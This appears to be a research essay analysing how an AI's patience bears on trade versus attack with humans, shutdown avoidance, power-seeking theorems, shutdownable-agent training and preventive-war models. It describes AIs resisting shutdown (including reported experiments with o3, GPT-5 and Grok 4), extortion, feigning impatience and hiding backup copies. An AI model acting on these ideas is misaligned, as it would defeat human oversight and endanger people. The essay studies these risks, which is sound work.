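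Each side gains only 3 from a round of trade, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the trading. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore conclude that peaceful trade is the best strategy for both sides, as long as it has no fixed end date. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful.

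### Adding discounting to the model

The 1,667 rounds assume that the AI values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that discounting would in general "simply mean more iterations were required for cooperation to dominate". That is true only if the AI is very patient. With a discount factor δ per round, n rounds of trade are worth

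3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ)

However large n becomes, this total stays below 3/(1−δ). It can exceed 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

| δ per round | Most that trade can be worth | Rounds needed to exceed 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never |

An AI with δ = 0.999 has an effective horizon of 1,000 rounds, but it would still prefer the attack. More generally, if trade brings c per round and an attack brings A once, an AI prefers trade only if its effective horizon is longer than A/c rounds, which is about 1,667 in this model. A perfectly patient AI would need the same number of rounds of trade to gain as much as it would from an attack.

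Whether this takes exceptional patience depends on how often the two sides trade. A δ of 0.9994 corresponds to an annual discount factor of 0.80 if a round lasts a day, and 0.993 if it lasts a month. An attack is worth about four and a half years of daily deals, or 139 years of monthly ones. Salib and Goldstein chose their numbers for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of how patient a real AI would have to be. Still, the comparison shows that people could make peace more attractive by trading with AIs more often, without making the AIs more patient.

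The risk that the arrangement will end has the same effect as impatience. If a perfectly patient AI sees a 0.1 percent chance in each round that humans will shut it down or cancel its rights, trade is worth 3,000 to it, and it prefers to attack. A steady decline in the value of trade also works like a discount. If human work became 0.1 percent less useful to the AI with every round, trade would again be worth 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell after AIs surpass them at every task, as long as AIs have better uses for their own time. They accept that their argument fails if human labour becomes worthless.

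Growth in the value of trade has the opposite effect. If δ is 0.999 but each round of trade is worth 0.05 percent more than the last, the total rises from 3,000 to almost 6,000, and trade becomes the better choice. This supports Salib and Goldstein's argument, because AIs that bring new inventions to market might well make trade more valuable over time.

The same condition applies to humans, who can also attack in this model. A person who trades monthly and discounts the future by 3 percent a year values trade at only about 1,200, and so would attack the AIs. An AI that foresaw this would attack too, however patient it was.

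Patience also makes peace more robust when the two sides distrust each other. Suppose the AI thinks that humans might attack at the outset, but that trade will continue forever if they don't. With δ = 0.9995, it prefers trade only if it puts the chance of an attack below 50 percent. With δ = 0.9999, that threshold rises to 96 percent, because the AI has much more to gain if the humans turn out to be peaceful.

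Another assumption exaggerates the importance of 1,667 rounds. In the model, an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. After 1,667 rounds, an attack would therefore lower its total. In reality, an AI that had traded profitably for years might keep its earnings and gain 5,000 more by attacking. Only future trade could then deter it, and a long history of peaceful deals would not make it safer. The requirement that δ exceed 0.9994 would still apply in every round.

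Cooperation would then break down if the end date were known. An appendix to the article gives a smaller example with three rounds, in which trade earns 4 per round and an attack earns 10. Trading in all three rounds earns 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking. But if the AI could trade for two rounds, keep the 8 it had earned, and then attack, it would finish with 18. The model also treats the attacker's gain as a single sum. If control brought benefits every year, patience would raise the value of an attack too.

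### Threats of later punishment

Patience can also restrain an AI by giving future punishment more weight in its decisions. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) analyses a game between a Farmer and a Sheriff. The Sheriff invests in the means of punishment and then demands a share of the harvest. The Farmer can hand it over at harvest time or refuse and be punished one period later. If the Farmer would lose H from the punishment, the Farmer meets any demand up to δH. With H = 100, a patient Farmer with δ = 0.9 hands over up to 90, while an impatient one with δ = 0.1 hands over no more than 10.

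Patience matters more when punishment is delayed longer. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units of computing power five years after breaking a rule. That threat outweighs a gain today of up to 95 units if the AI's annual discount factor is 0.99, but only up to 3 units if it is 0.5. Courts, audits and investigations often take years, so they would do little to deter an impatient AI unless the penalties were enormous. A patient AI would take them seriously, provided it expected humans to still be able to punish it by then.

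Levine and colleagues focused more on the disadvantages of patience. Their Sheriff may contribute nothing and live by extortion, and a patient Farmer is an easier victim. In one version of the model, halving the Farmer's discount factor cuts the Sheriff's demand to a quarter of its previous level, because the Farmer fears punishment half as much and the Sheriff therefore also invests less in the ability to punish. Impatient Farmers grow less wheat because they invest less in their crops, but they keep more of what they grow. Under some conditions, this lets them survive indefinitely alongside patient Farmers.

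Threats could therefore work against people as well as for them. By threatening future harm, an AI could extort more from patient people than from impatient ones. A patient AI would also have a reason to seem impatient, since the Farmer's advantage depends on the Sheriff knowing the Farmer's discount factor. If people believed it was impatient, they might stop relying on delayed penalties that would have deterred it.

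### How patient savers grow rich

A patient AI may be able to gain a lot of power without breaking any rules, by saving. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey suggested that if people discount the future at different rates, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households can't borrow against future wages, and in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital while the others live on their wages. Levine and colleagues also cite work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that in an idealised market, being more patient eventually matters more than being better at learning.

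A simple case shows how slowly this happens. Suppose an AI and the rest of society earn the same return on their wealth, and each gets a logarithmic benefit from spending, so that doubling its spending always adds the same amount. Each then spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every year, equal to its discount rate. If the AI's rate is 1 percent and everyone else's is 3 percent, the AI's wealth grows about 2 percentage points faster. Starting with 1 percent of all wealth, it needs the ratio between its wealth and everyone else's to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes

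ln(99)/0.02 ≈ 230 years

If the AI also earned a return 3 percentage points higher than everyone else's, it would need only about 92 years. An AI that also invested better could therefore grow rich much faster than one that was only more patient.

This gives a patient AI a reason to keep the peace, because a war could destroy the economy it is investing in. But the reason is weaker than it seems, since even at a discount rate of 1 percent, the AI gives an outcome 230 years away only a tenth of the weight it would give the same outcome today. The AI also needs its property to stay secure for all that time. With a 2 percent chance of permanent shutdown each year, its effective discount rate would rise to about 3 percent, so it would spend its wealth as fast as everyone else and lose the advantage of its patience.

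## How patience raises the value of avoiding shutdown and keeping options open

An AI that saves for later gains nothing from its savings if someone shuts it down first, so patience also gives it a reason to stay in operation. It has this reason even when there is no opponent who might bargain or retaliate. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per period, and its operators plan to shut it down at the end of the current one. The points it could earn in later periods are worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1−δ) to it now. It would give up to 9 points today to keep running indefinitely if δ is 0.9, and up to 99 if δ is 0.99.

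The agent would give up less to remove a smaller risk of shutdown. With δ = 0.99, it would give up at most 9.9 points to remove a 10 percent chance of shutdown. Dangers that it can't avoid also reduce this amount. For example, a 1 percent chance of breaking down in each later period would roughly halve what it would give up to avoid a certain shutdown.

The calculation assumes that the agent's goal gives it something to gain by continuing to run. An agent that expected its later periods to go badly would accept a loss to bring about its own shutdown. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove whether goals that favour continuing are more common than goals that favour shutdown.

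### Why most reward functions favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agents act optimally, so γ here is also the agent's own discount factor. In the paper's main example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The other two lead to areas on the left and right, each with two states. The agent can stay in only one of the states on the left, but in either of those on the right.

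"Power" in this work means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same random reward for ever. Each state on the right has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

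Turner and colleagues proved that going right is at least as good as going left for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of "most". If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states on the two sides makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, so left can never have a majority. Right also has a second place to stay, which gives it a strict majority for some sets of rewards.

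A simpler graph makes the effect of γ easier to see. Suppose an agent can shut down and collect that state's reward for ever, or spend one step in a corridor and then settle in whichever of n rooms has the highest reward. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that shutdown is the best choice is

1/2 − γ(n/(n+1) − 1/2)

| γ | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
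| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 30% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 10% | 1% |

When γ is 0, the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor and ignores the rooms. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering, and shutdown is the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of every one of the n rooms. Whether the agent avoids shutdown therefore depends on both its patience and the number of options. An impatient agent gains little from having 99 rooms, and a patient agent with only two rooms would still choose shutdown a third of the time.

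One of the theorems holds for every value of γ, but only if one set of options contains an exact copy of the other, a hard condition to meet. The theorem about shutdown needs much less symmetry but applies only when γ is 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and ignores anything temporary. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies at once reaches only a "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying at once, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

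Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that increases power when γ is 1 also increases it when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether results about which actions are optimal carry over in the same way. They also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### From reward functions to trained agents

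Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and an agent may learn a goal that differs from its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the argument to this case. They consider all training-compatible goals, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Training places no limits on how such a goal ranks situations the agent has never met.

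A trained agent may enter a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent can then collect many times the reward it could collect only once by shutting down, so it does better by continuing. With n suitable states there are n such swaps, and at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown.

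A higher discount factor makes more states suitable. A state is suitable if the agent's visits to it, discounted by γ for each step of delay, add up to more than 1. If the agent first reaches a state after k steps and then stays there, the total is γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ). This exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. If there were one such state at each distance, at least 95.7 percent of goals would favour avoiding shutdown at γ = 0.9, and at least 99.8 percent at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5, only the nearest state would be suitable, and at least half of goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

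Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind their result:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- It is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

The result also depends on rewarding shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting that state's reward for ever. With a one-off reward, a patient agent will avoid shutdown even if continuing earns very little per step. At γ = 0.99, it would pass up 1 point for shutting down if continuing earned more than 0.01 points per step.

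### How much a patient agent would pay

Neither of these arguments shows how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) comes closer, with three theorems about an agent that has a shutdown button. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley assumes only that the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, not that it maximises expected reward.

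The first theorem concerns an agent that can influence the button, loses nothing by doing so, and has no objection to it. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed.

The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It could find between 0 and 5 facts before an early shutdown, or between 0 and 5 before a late one, which makes 36 possible pairs. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. For example, if it values three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one equally, adding one fact to either side will make the agent prefer that side.

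In the third theorem, the agent has to give something up to influence the button. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, which takes little patience, and doesn't care whether shutdown comes now or after a period in which it finds nothing. It would then give up this period's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. With exponential discounting, an agent with δ = 0.5 would give up as many as 50 facts for this, and an agent with δ = 0.9 as many as 90. Likewise, an agent that wants to be off will give up more now to cause a shutdown later if it is more patient.

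Thornley concludes that patience trades off against the ability to shut an agent down. Developers could make the button harder to tamper with, but to make it hard enough they would need to know how patient the agent is. For the agent that earns 1 point per period, a safeguard that it must give up 20 points to defeat is enough if δ is 0.9 but far too weak if δ is 0.99.

Training the agent to dislike tampering runs into the same difficulty, because the dislike has to outweigh everything the agent expects to gain from tampering. The dislike may also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block someone's way to the button might still talk that person out of pressing it, or build a decoy. A patient agent has more reason to spend time looking for a method that its training didn't cover.

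Developers could instead train the agent to favour early results. Thornley considers this promising but points out that it makes the agent less useful, since an agent with no patience would never accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The approach could work if tampering always required a bigger sacrifice than an agent patient enough to be useful would accept.

### What the share of goals says about real agents

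The philosopher David Thorstad published two critiques of these arguments in June 2026. In one, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he objects that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about how the agent will behave. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more rearrangements that make him a criminal. But the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because he didn't get his values at random.

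Thorstad also shows that counting options can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 places to stay and the rest of the world has nine, a perfectly patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland 92 percent of the time. By this reasoning, developers could make an agent safe by adding more harmless states. More plausibly, the agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to its choice in the original argument either.

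This is a strong objection to treating a share of reward functions as a probability. It doesn't affect the earlier calculation for an agent known to earn a point in every period, because that calculation doesn't count reward functions. Such an agent would still give up more to avoid shutdown the more patient it is, but the theorems don't establish how likely training is to produce one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar. If every goal compatible with training were equally likely, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. Language models generalise much better because they learn what theft is and can recognise it in unfamiliar cases. They might recognise a request to shut down in the same way. The assumption of equal likelihood is indeed implausible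 for these models. But the agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin shows that training can also leave important parts of a goal undetermined, so nobody knows the true share.

### When someone asks the agent to shut down

Thornley's theorems don't rely on counting goals, so Thorstad objects instead that they describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares what people want might likewise prefer to keep running and still obey a request to shut down. It could also take the request as a sign that continuing would cause harm.

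How much such a warning helps depends on the agent's patience and on what it cares about. Suppose an agent expects 99 points from continuing, and a request to shut down convinces it that continuing has a 10 percent chance of leading instead to a disaster it values at −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 99 − 0.1 × 1,000, or about −11, so the agent shuts down. With δ = 0.999, continuing would have been worth 999 points, and the same warning would lower that only to about 799. The more patient agent would keep going unless the disaster did lasting damage, because patience would give that damage more weight too. The warning would not change the mind of an agent that cared only about paperclips.

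Thorstad's reply therefore works for an agent that shares human concerns at least to some degree. He accepts that advocates of the shutdown problem could assume an agent without them, but argues that they would have to defend that assumption, which Thornley's proofs don't do.

Experiments on current models offer little evidence either way about patience. In a study discussed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept answering problems 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models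 by explaining more clearly how to comply. The models could gain only a few more answers by continuing, so a drive to finish the task explains the results better than concern for a distant future.

### Why avoiding shutdown is not the same as takeover

An agent might go to great lengths to avoid shutdown and still have no interest in disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and very few want to rule the world. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is compatible with any goal, including saving whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

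The value an agent places on staying in operation is also only an upper limit on what it would give up to do so. An agent that values its later periods at 99 points might give up 60 for control over its operators, but only if it had no option that required a smaller sacrifice. If it could get the same security by giving up 2 points to hide a backup copy, or none by doing good work that its operators want to continue, it would choose one of those. Patience makes methods that require larger sacrifices worth considering, but takeover becomes attractive only if the other methods are likely to fail or if control brings large benefits of its own. The analysis changes when the humans can also strike first.

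### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley's second and third theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two options, it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. They would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and experiences up to its shutdown. Such an agent would choose the better of two ten-day trajectories but would choose at random between a ten-day and a twenty-day one, however good or bad either was.

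Random choice of this kind can occur in everyday decisions. Thornley gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

Outside a laboratory, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between plans that make different run lengths more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the proposed agent would never give up anything it values to shift probability from one run length to another. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it, and it would lose one paperclip by resisting.

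| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The proposed agent compares the plans separately for each trajectory length and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths. It behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. It could still be perfectly patient about paperclips within a trajectory, so the proposal would stop patience from leading to resistance without making the agent short-sighted.

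A clever trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of exchanges that left it worse off. The agent might complete its preferences to protect itself, but Thornley argues that making a plan and sticking to it would protect it just as well.

A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only resistance that reduces what the agent achieves before shutdown. Suppose that resisting also involved stealing computers, which let the agent make four extra paperclips immediately. It would then make four paperclips if shut down early and six if shut down late, compared with one and three if it allowed shutdown, so it would resist. An agent that doesn't care when it is shut down can still have reason to seize resources that it can use before then.

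### Training results and the cost in performance

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents in this way. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks that had to cope with unfamiliar environments. Each environment is a small grid in which the agent collects coins before a time limit and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier attempts. For a coin of value c, it earns

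λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of trajectory lengths available, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its present length, and m is the most coins it could collect with that length. Including m keeps a longer trajectory from earning more reward just because it offers more coins. The constant λ was 0.9 in the grid experiments. If two lengths are available and the agent chose the same one on its first two attempts, the multiplier on the third is 0.9 if it repeats that length and 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random.

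Cullen and colleagues trained two kinds of agent and tested them on grids they had not seen before. Both kinds collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. These shares were 11 and 18 percent higher than those of agents with ordinary rewards, perhaps because random choice reduced overfitting. The two kinds scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of randomness, where an even split between two lengths scores 1. In a single grid, 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79 percent of the time. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the task scored 1.0 for collecting coins and 0.96 for randomness.

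Choosing at random between lengths is a step towards the main aim, an agent that won't give anything up to influence its shutdown. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this directly with two language models. Training reduced the average probability of giving something up from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Giving something up was Qwen's most likely choice on 59 percent of prompts before training and 1 percent after. This is a large improvement in a situation the training didn't cover, but an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's conditions would never give anything up to influence its shutdown.

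Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent in a grid can collect a coin worth 2 within the normal time limit, or press a button to extend the limit and collect one worth 4. An agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 100 and the second would average 51. Thorstad compares the second agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness isn't the total value of coins, because maximising that total would require the agent to prefer longer trajectories.

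The loss from choosing at random may be confined to tests like these. If Thornley is right, a competent agent in the real world would see some chance of every length whatever it did, so it would choose between plans by comparing them at each length. It would still refuse to spend resources on anything whose only benefit was to keep it running, such as renewing the rental of its own server. Operators could easily renew the rental for an agent they check every day, but would find this harder for an agent that had to work for years without supervision. Such long-running work also requires the most patience.

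## Why patient rivals may fight when victory is permanent

An AI that might resist shutdown gives people a reason to act first, and the AI may anticipate this. Saklakov describes the situation as a game in which humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down early, while the AI either cooperates or fights. The game has both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium if confrontation would leave the AI worse off, but conflict is the only equilibrium if the AI would gain from it.

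Economists and political scientists have long studied similar standoffs between states, and between groups within a state. Patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it has the opposite effect in some of their models. When a fight can settle a rivalry for good, patient rivals may have more reason to start one.

### Early models of harmful patience

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled rivals who compete for resources over time. The more the rivals valued the future, the more resources they wasted. Larger initial resources, faster potential growth and more effective methods of conflict also increased the waste. Patience made these rivals spend more on arms, but it couldn't affect whether they fought because they had no option to settle.

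Patience can also delay an agreement that both sides want. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt and then decide, in each period, whether to keep to it. In the second stage, patience helps sustain cooperation, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first stage, each state holds out for the agreement it prefers. A patient state loses less by waiting and gains more from better terms, because it cares about all the years in which they will apply.

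In one of Fearon's examples, winning the bargaining contest is worth 20 percent more to a state than conceding. If both states discount the future by 10 percent a year, then in the least efficient equilibrium they take a year on average to agree. At 1 percent, the same formula gives ten years, and the delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. Fearon thought this could help explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

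The result is less certain to hold when the two sides can propose compromises. In standard models where they can offer any division and know each other's costs, they agree at once, however patient they are. When they are unsure of each other's costs, only some equilibria have long delays. Delay is also less dangerous than war, though an AI and its developers might remain a threat to each other while they bargain.

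In 2000 Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas treated arming and fighting as separate choices, so rivals could build up weapons and then settle. They found that patience made settlement less likely, even when neither side misjudged the other's strength.

### When victory saves the cost of future arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, turned this idea into a model simple enough to test. Two rivals compete in each period for a prize worth Y, such as the income from an oilfield. They spend a combined E on arms each period, because a side that disarmed would have no bargaining power. A fight causes a one-time loss of D. The winner keeps the whole prize in every later period and needs no more arms, while the loser gets nothing.

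The rivals have already paid for the current period's arms when they decide whether to fight. If they settle now and in every later period, the value to the two of them together is

Y/(1−δ) − δE/(1−δ)

If they fight, it is

Y/(1−δ) − D

Fighting is therefore worth more in total when the arms it saves are worth more than what it destroys:

δE/(1−δ) > D, or δ > D/(E+D)

Below this threshold, one rival can pay the other enough for both to prefer peace. Above it, no payment is enough, because peace leaves them less to share than they together expect from fighting. This can happen even if neither side is angry or mistaken and both are equally strong.

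With D = 30 and E = 60, the threshold is 30/90, or 1/3. At δ = 0.5, victory saves future arms spending worth 60 today, twice what the fight destroys. Rivals fight if their effective horizon is longer than 1 + D/E periods, which is only 1.5 periods here.

Arms rarely cost this much compared with the damage of a war. McBride and Skaperdas note that countries spent around 2.5 percent of their national income on their armed forces in 2007. Suppose two rivals spend that share of their combined income, and a war would destroy a full year of it. The threshold discount factor is then 100/102.5, or about 0.976 a year, which gives an effective horizon of 41 years. Rivals who discounted the future by 3 percent a year would settle, because their horizon is only about 34 years, while rivals with an annual discount factor of 0.99 would fight.

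When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its own level of arms, more patient rivals also armed more heavily, because they valued the winner's reward more. If a fight destroys half of one period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles spending on arms. Keeping the peace then requires more arms spending, which strengthens the case for fighting to end the rivalry.

The harm to the loser could outweigh the saving on arms. The model assumes that the loser just goes without the prize. If defeat also took a further 60 from the loser in every later period, that would cancel the saving of 60, and fighting would never be worth more in total, however patient the rivals were. For a people who expected defeat to mean extinction or permanent subjection, the harm could be far larger than any saving.

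### The experiment with 72 students

McBride and Skaperdas tested the model on 72 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played in pairs, changing partners after every match. Each chose to split the prize or to "flip", and the instructions used neutral language. If both chose to split, each received 50 of the prize's 100 points in every round, minus 30 for arms, and so earned 20.

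If either student chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and earned nothing afterwards. The students made one choice per match, knowing the chance of another round. The researchers used the same three probabilities as Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, in which subjects had cooperated more as the chance of another round rose.

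| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Choices to flip | Matches that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

Fights were more common than choices to fight because one student could start a fight alone. The large jump between the first two rows matches the prediction, since the threshold of 1/3 lies between them. The small rise between the last two rows is not statistically significant, although the expected gain from flipping grew from 15 points to 75. The share of flips climbed from 51 to 73 percent in the session where the chance of another round rose over time, but it did not climb in the other two sessions.

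Students varied a good deal. Just over half flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero, and five never flipped. McBride and Skaperdas suggest risk aversion as one reason, since the loser of a fight gave up a guaranteed income.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives when they face them. It is weaker evidence of how often rivals outside a laboratory face them, because the researchers fixed the cost of arms, gave the students no way to disarm and eliminated every loser.

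### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Rivals can also have a reason to fight if one side is gaining strength, even when arms cost nothing. In a preventive war, the declining side attacks before the balance shifts too far against it. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

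In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested a model of preventive war that Fearon proposed in 1995. Two sides divide a resource worth 1 in each period. Side A, which is growing stronger, proposes a division, and side B accepts it or goes to war. War costs each side c, and the winner keeps the resource for ever. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period.

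From the second period, A will offer B only enough to make war not worthwhile, which is a share of 1 − p₂ − c(1−δ). A might promise to be more generous, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The most A can do for B is to hand over the whole resource in the first period. B still attacks if war now is worth more than that offer followed by the smaller shares:

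(1−p₁)/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c(1−δ))/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and cancelling terms gives a simpler condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)²

In Tingley's experiment, A's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and war cost each side 0.2. At δ = 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so A can prevent war by offering B about 0.73 of the resource in the first period. At δ = 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B attacks no matter what A offers. The switch from peace to war comes at exactly δ = 0.5.

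The more patient B is, the smaller the shift in power it will tolerate. If A starts with a 30 percent chance of winning and war costs 0.2, the condition gives these limits:

| δ | Highest later chance of winning for A that B will accept |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% |

*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) argues that a high enough cost of war to the declining side can prevent the attack. In Tingley's example, the cost to B would have to be 1.33 times the whole resource for one period at δ = 0.7, and 6 times at δ = 0.9. The 2021 paper also adds trade barriers to the usual model, which can reduce the declining side's incentive to attack by shrinking the resource that the two sides divide.

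The result in the last row of the table is extreme, since few states would start a war over a shift of 0.3 percentage points. This result depends partly on the assumption that A makes every offer and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Suppose instead that war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource and that the two sides split the saving from peace evenly. An almost perfectly patient B would then attack only if A's chance of winning was about to rise by more than 12.5 percentage points.

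### What happened in Tingley's experiment

Tingley had 36 people play the game with a 30 percent chance of another period and another 36 play with a 70 percent chance. Everyone played against 11 different opponents and then repeated the series. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer in the second series, when the players had some experience.

| First offers to B | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 |
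|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 63% |
| Half the resource or more | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 of the resource or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is weak evidence (one-tailed p = 0.08). But many players at δ = 0.3 had good reason to reject, because the average offer was 0.63 and the lowest acceptable offer in the model was about 0.73. Generous offers are a better test, since an impatient B should accept them and a patient B should not. For those offers, the difference was 26 percentage points (p < 0.01).

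The players seem to have learned the logic gradually. In the first series, the rejection rates for all offers were almost identical, at 55 and 54 percent. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 version with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games rejected offers about 9 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, but the margin of error included zero.

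As in the other experiment, δ was the chance that the game would continue. The players didn't have to wait months or years for their rewards, so neither experiment measured the effect of caring more or less about the distant future.

### How far the conditions hold between humans and AI

Both models assume that a loser can't fight back and that nobody can enforce a promise about future strength. McBride and Skaperdas's model also requires peace to have running costs. Fearon's model of preventive war doesn't, because the shift in power gives the declining side a reason to attack.

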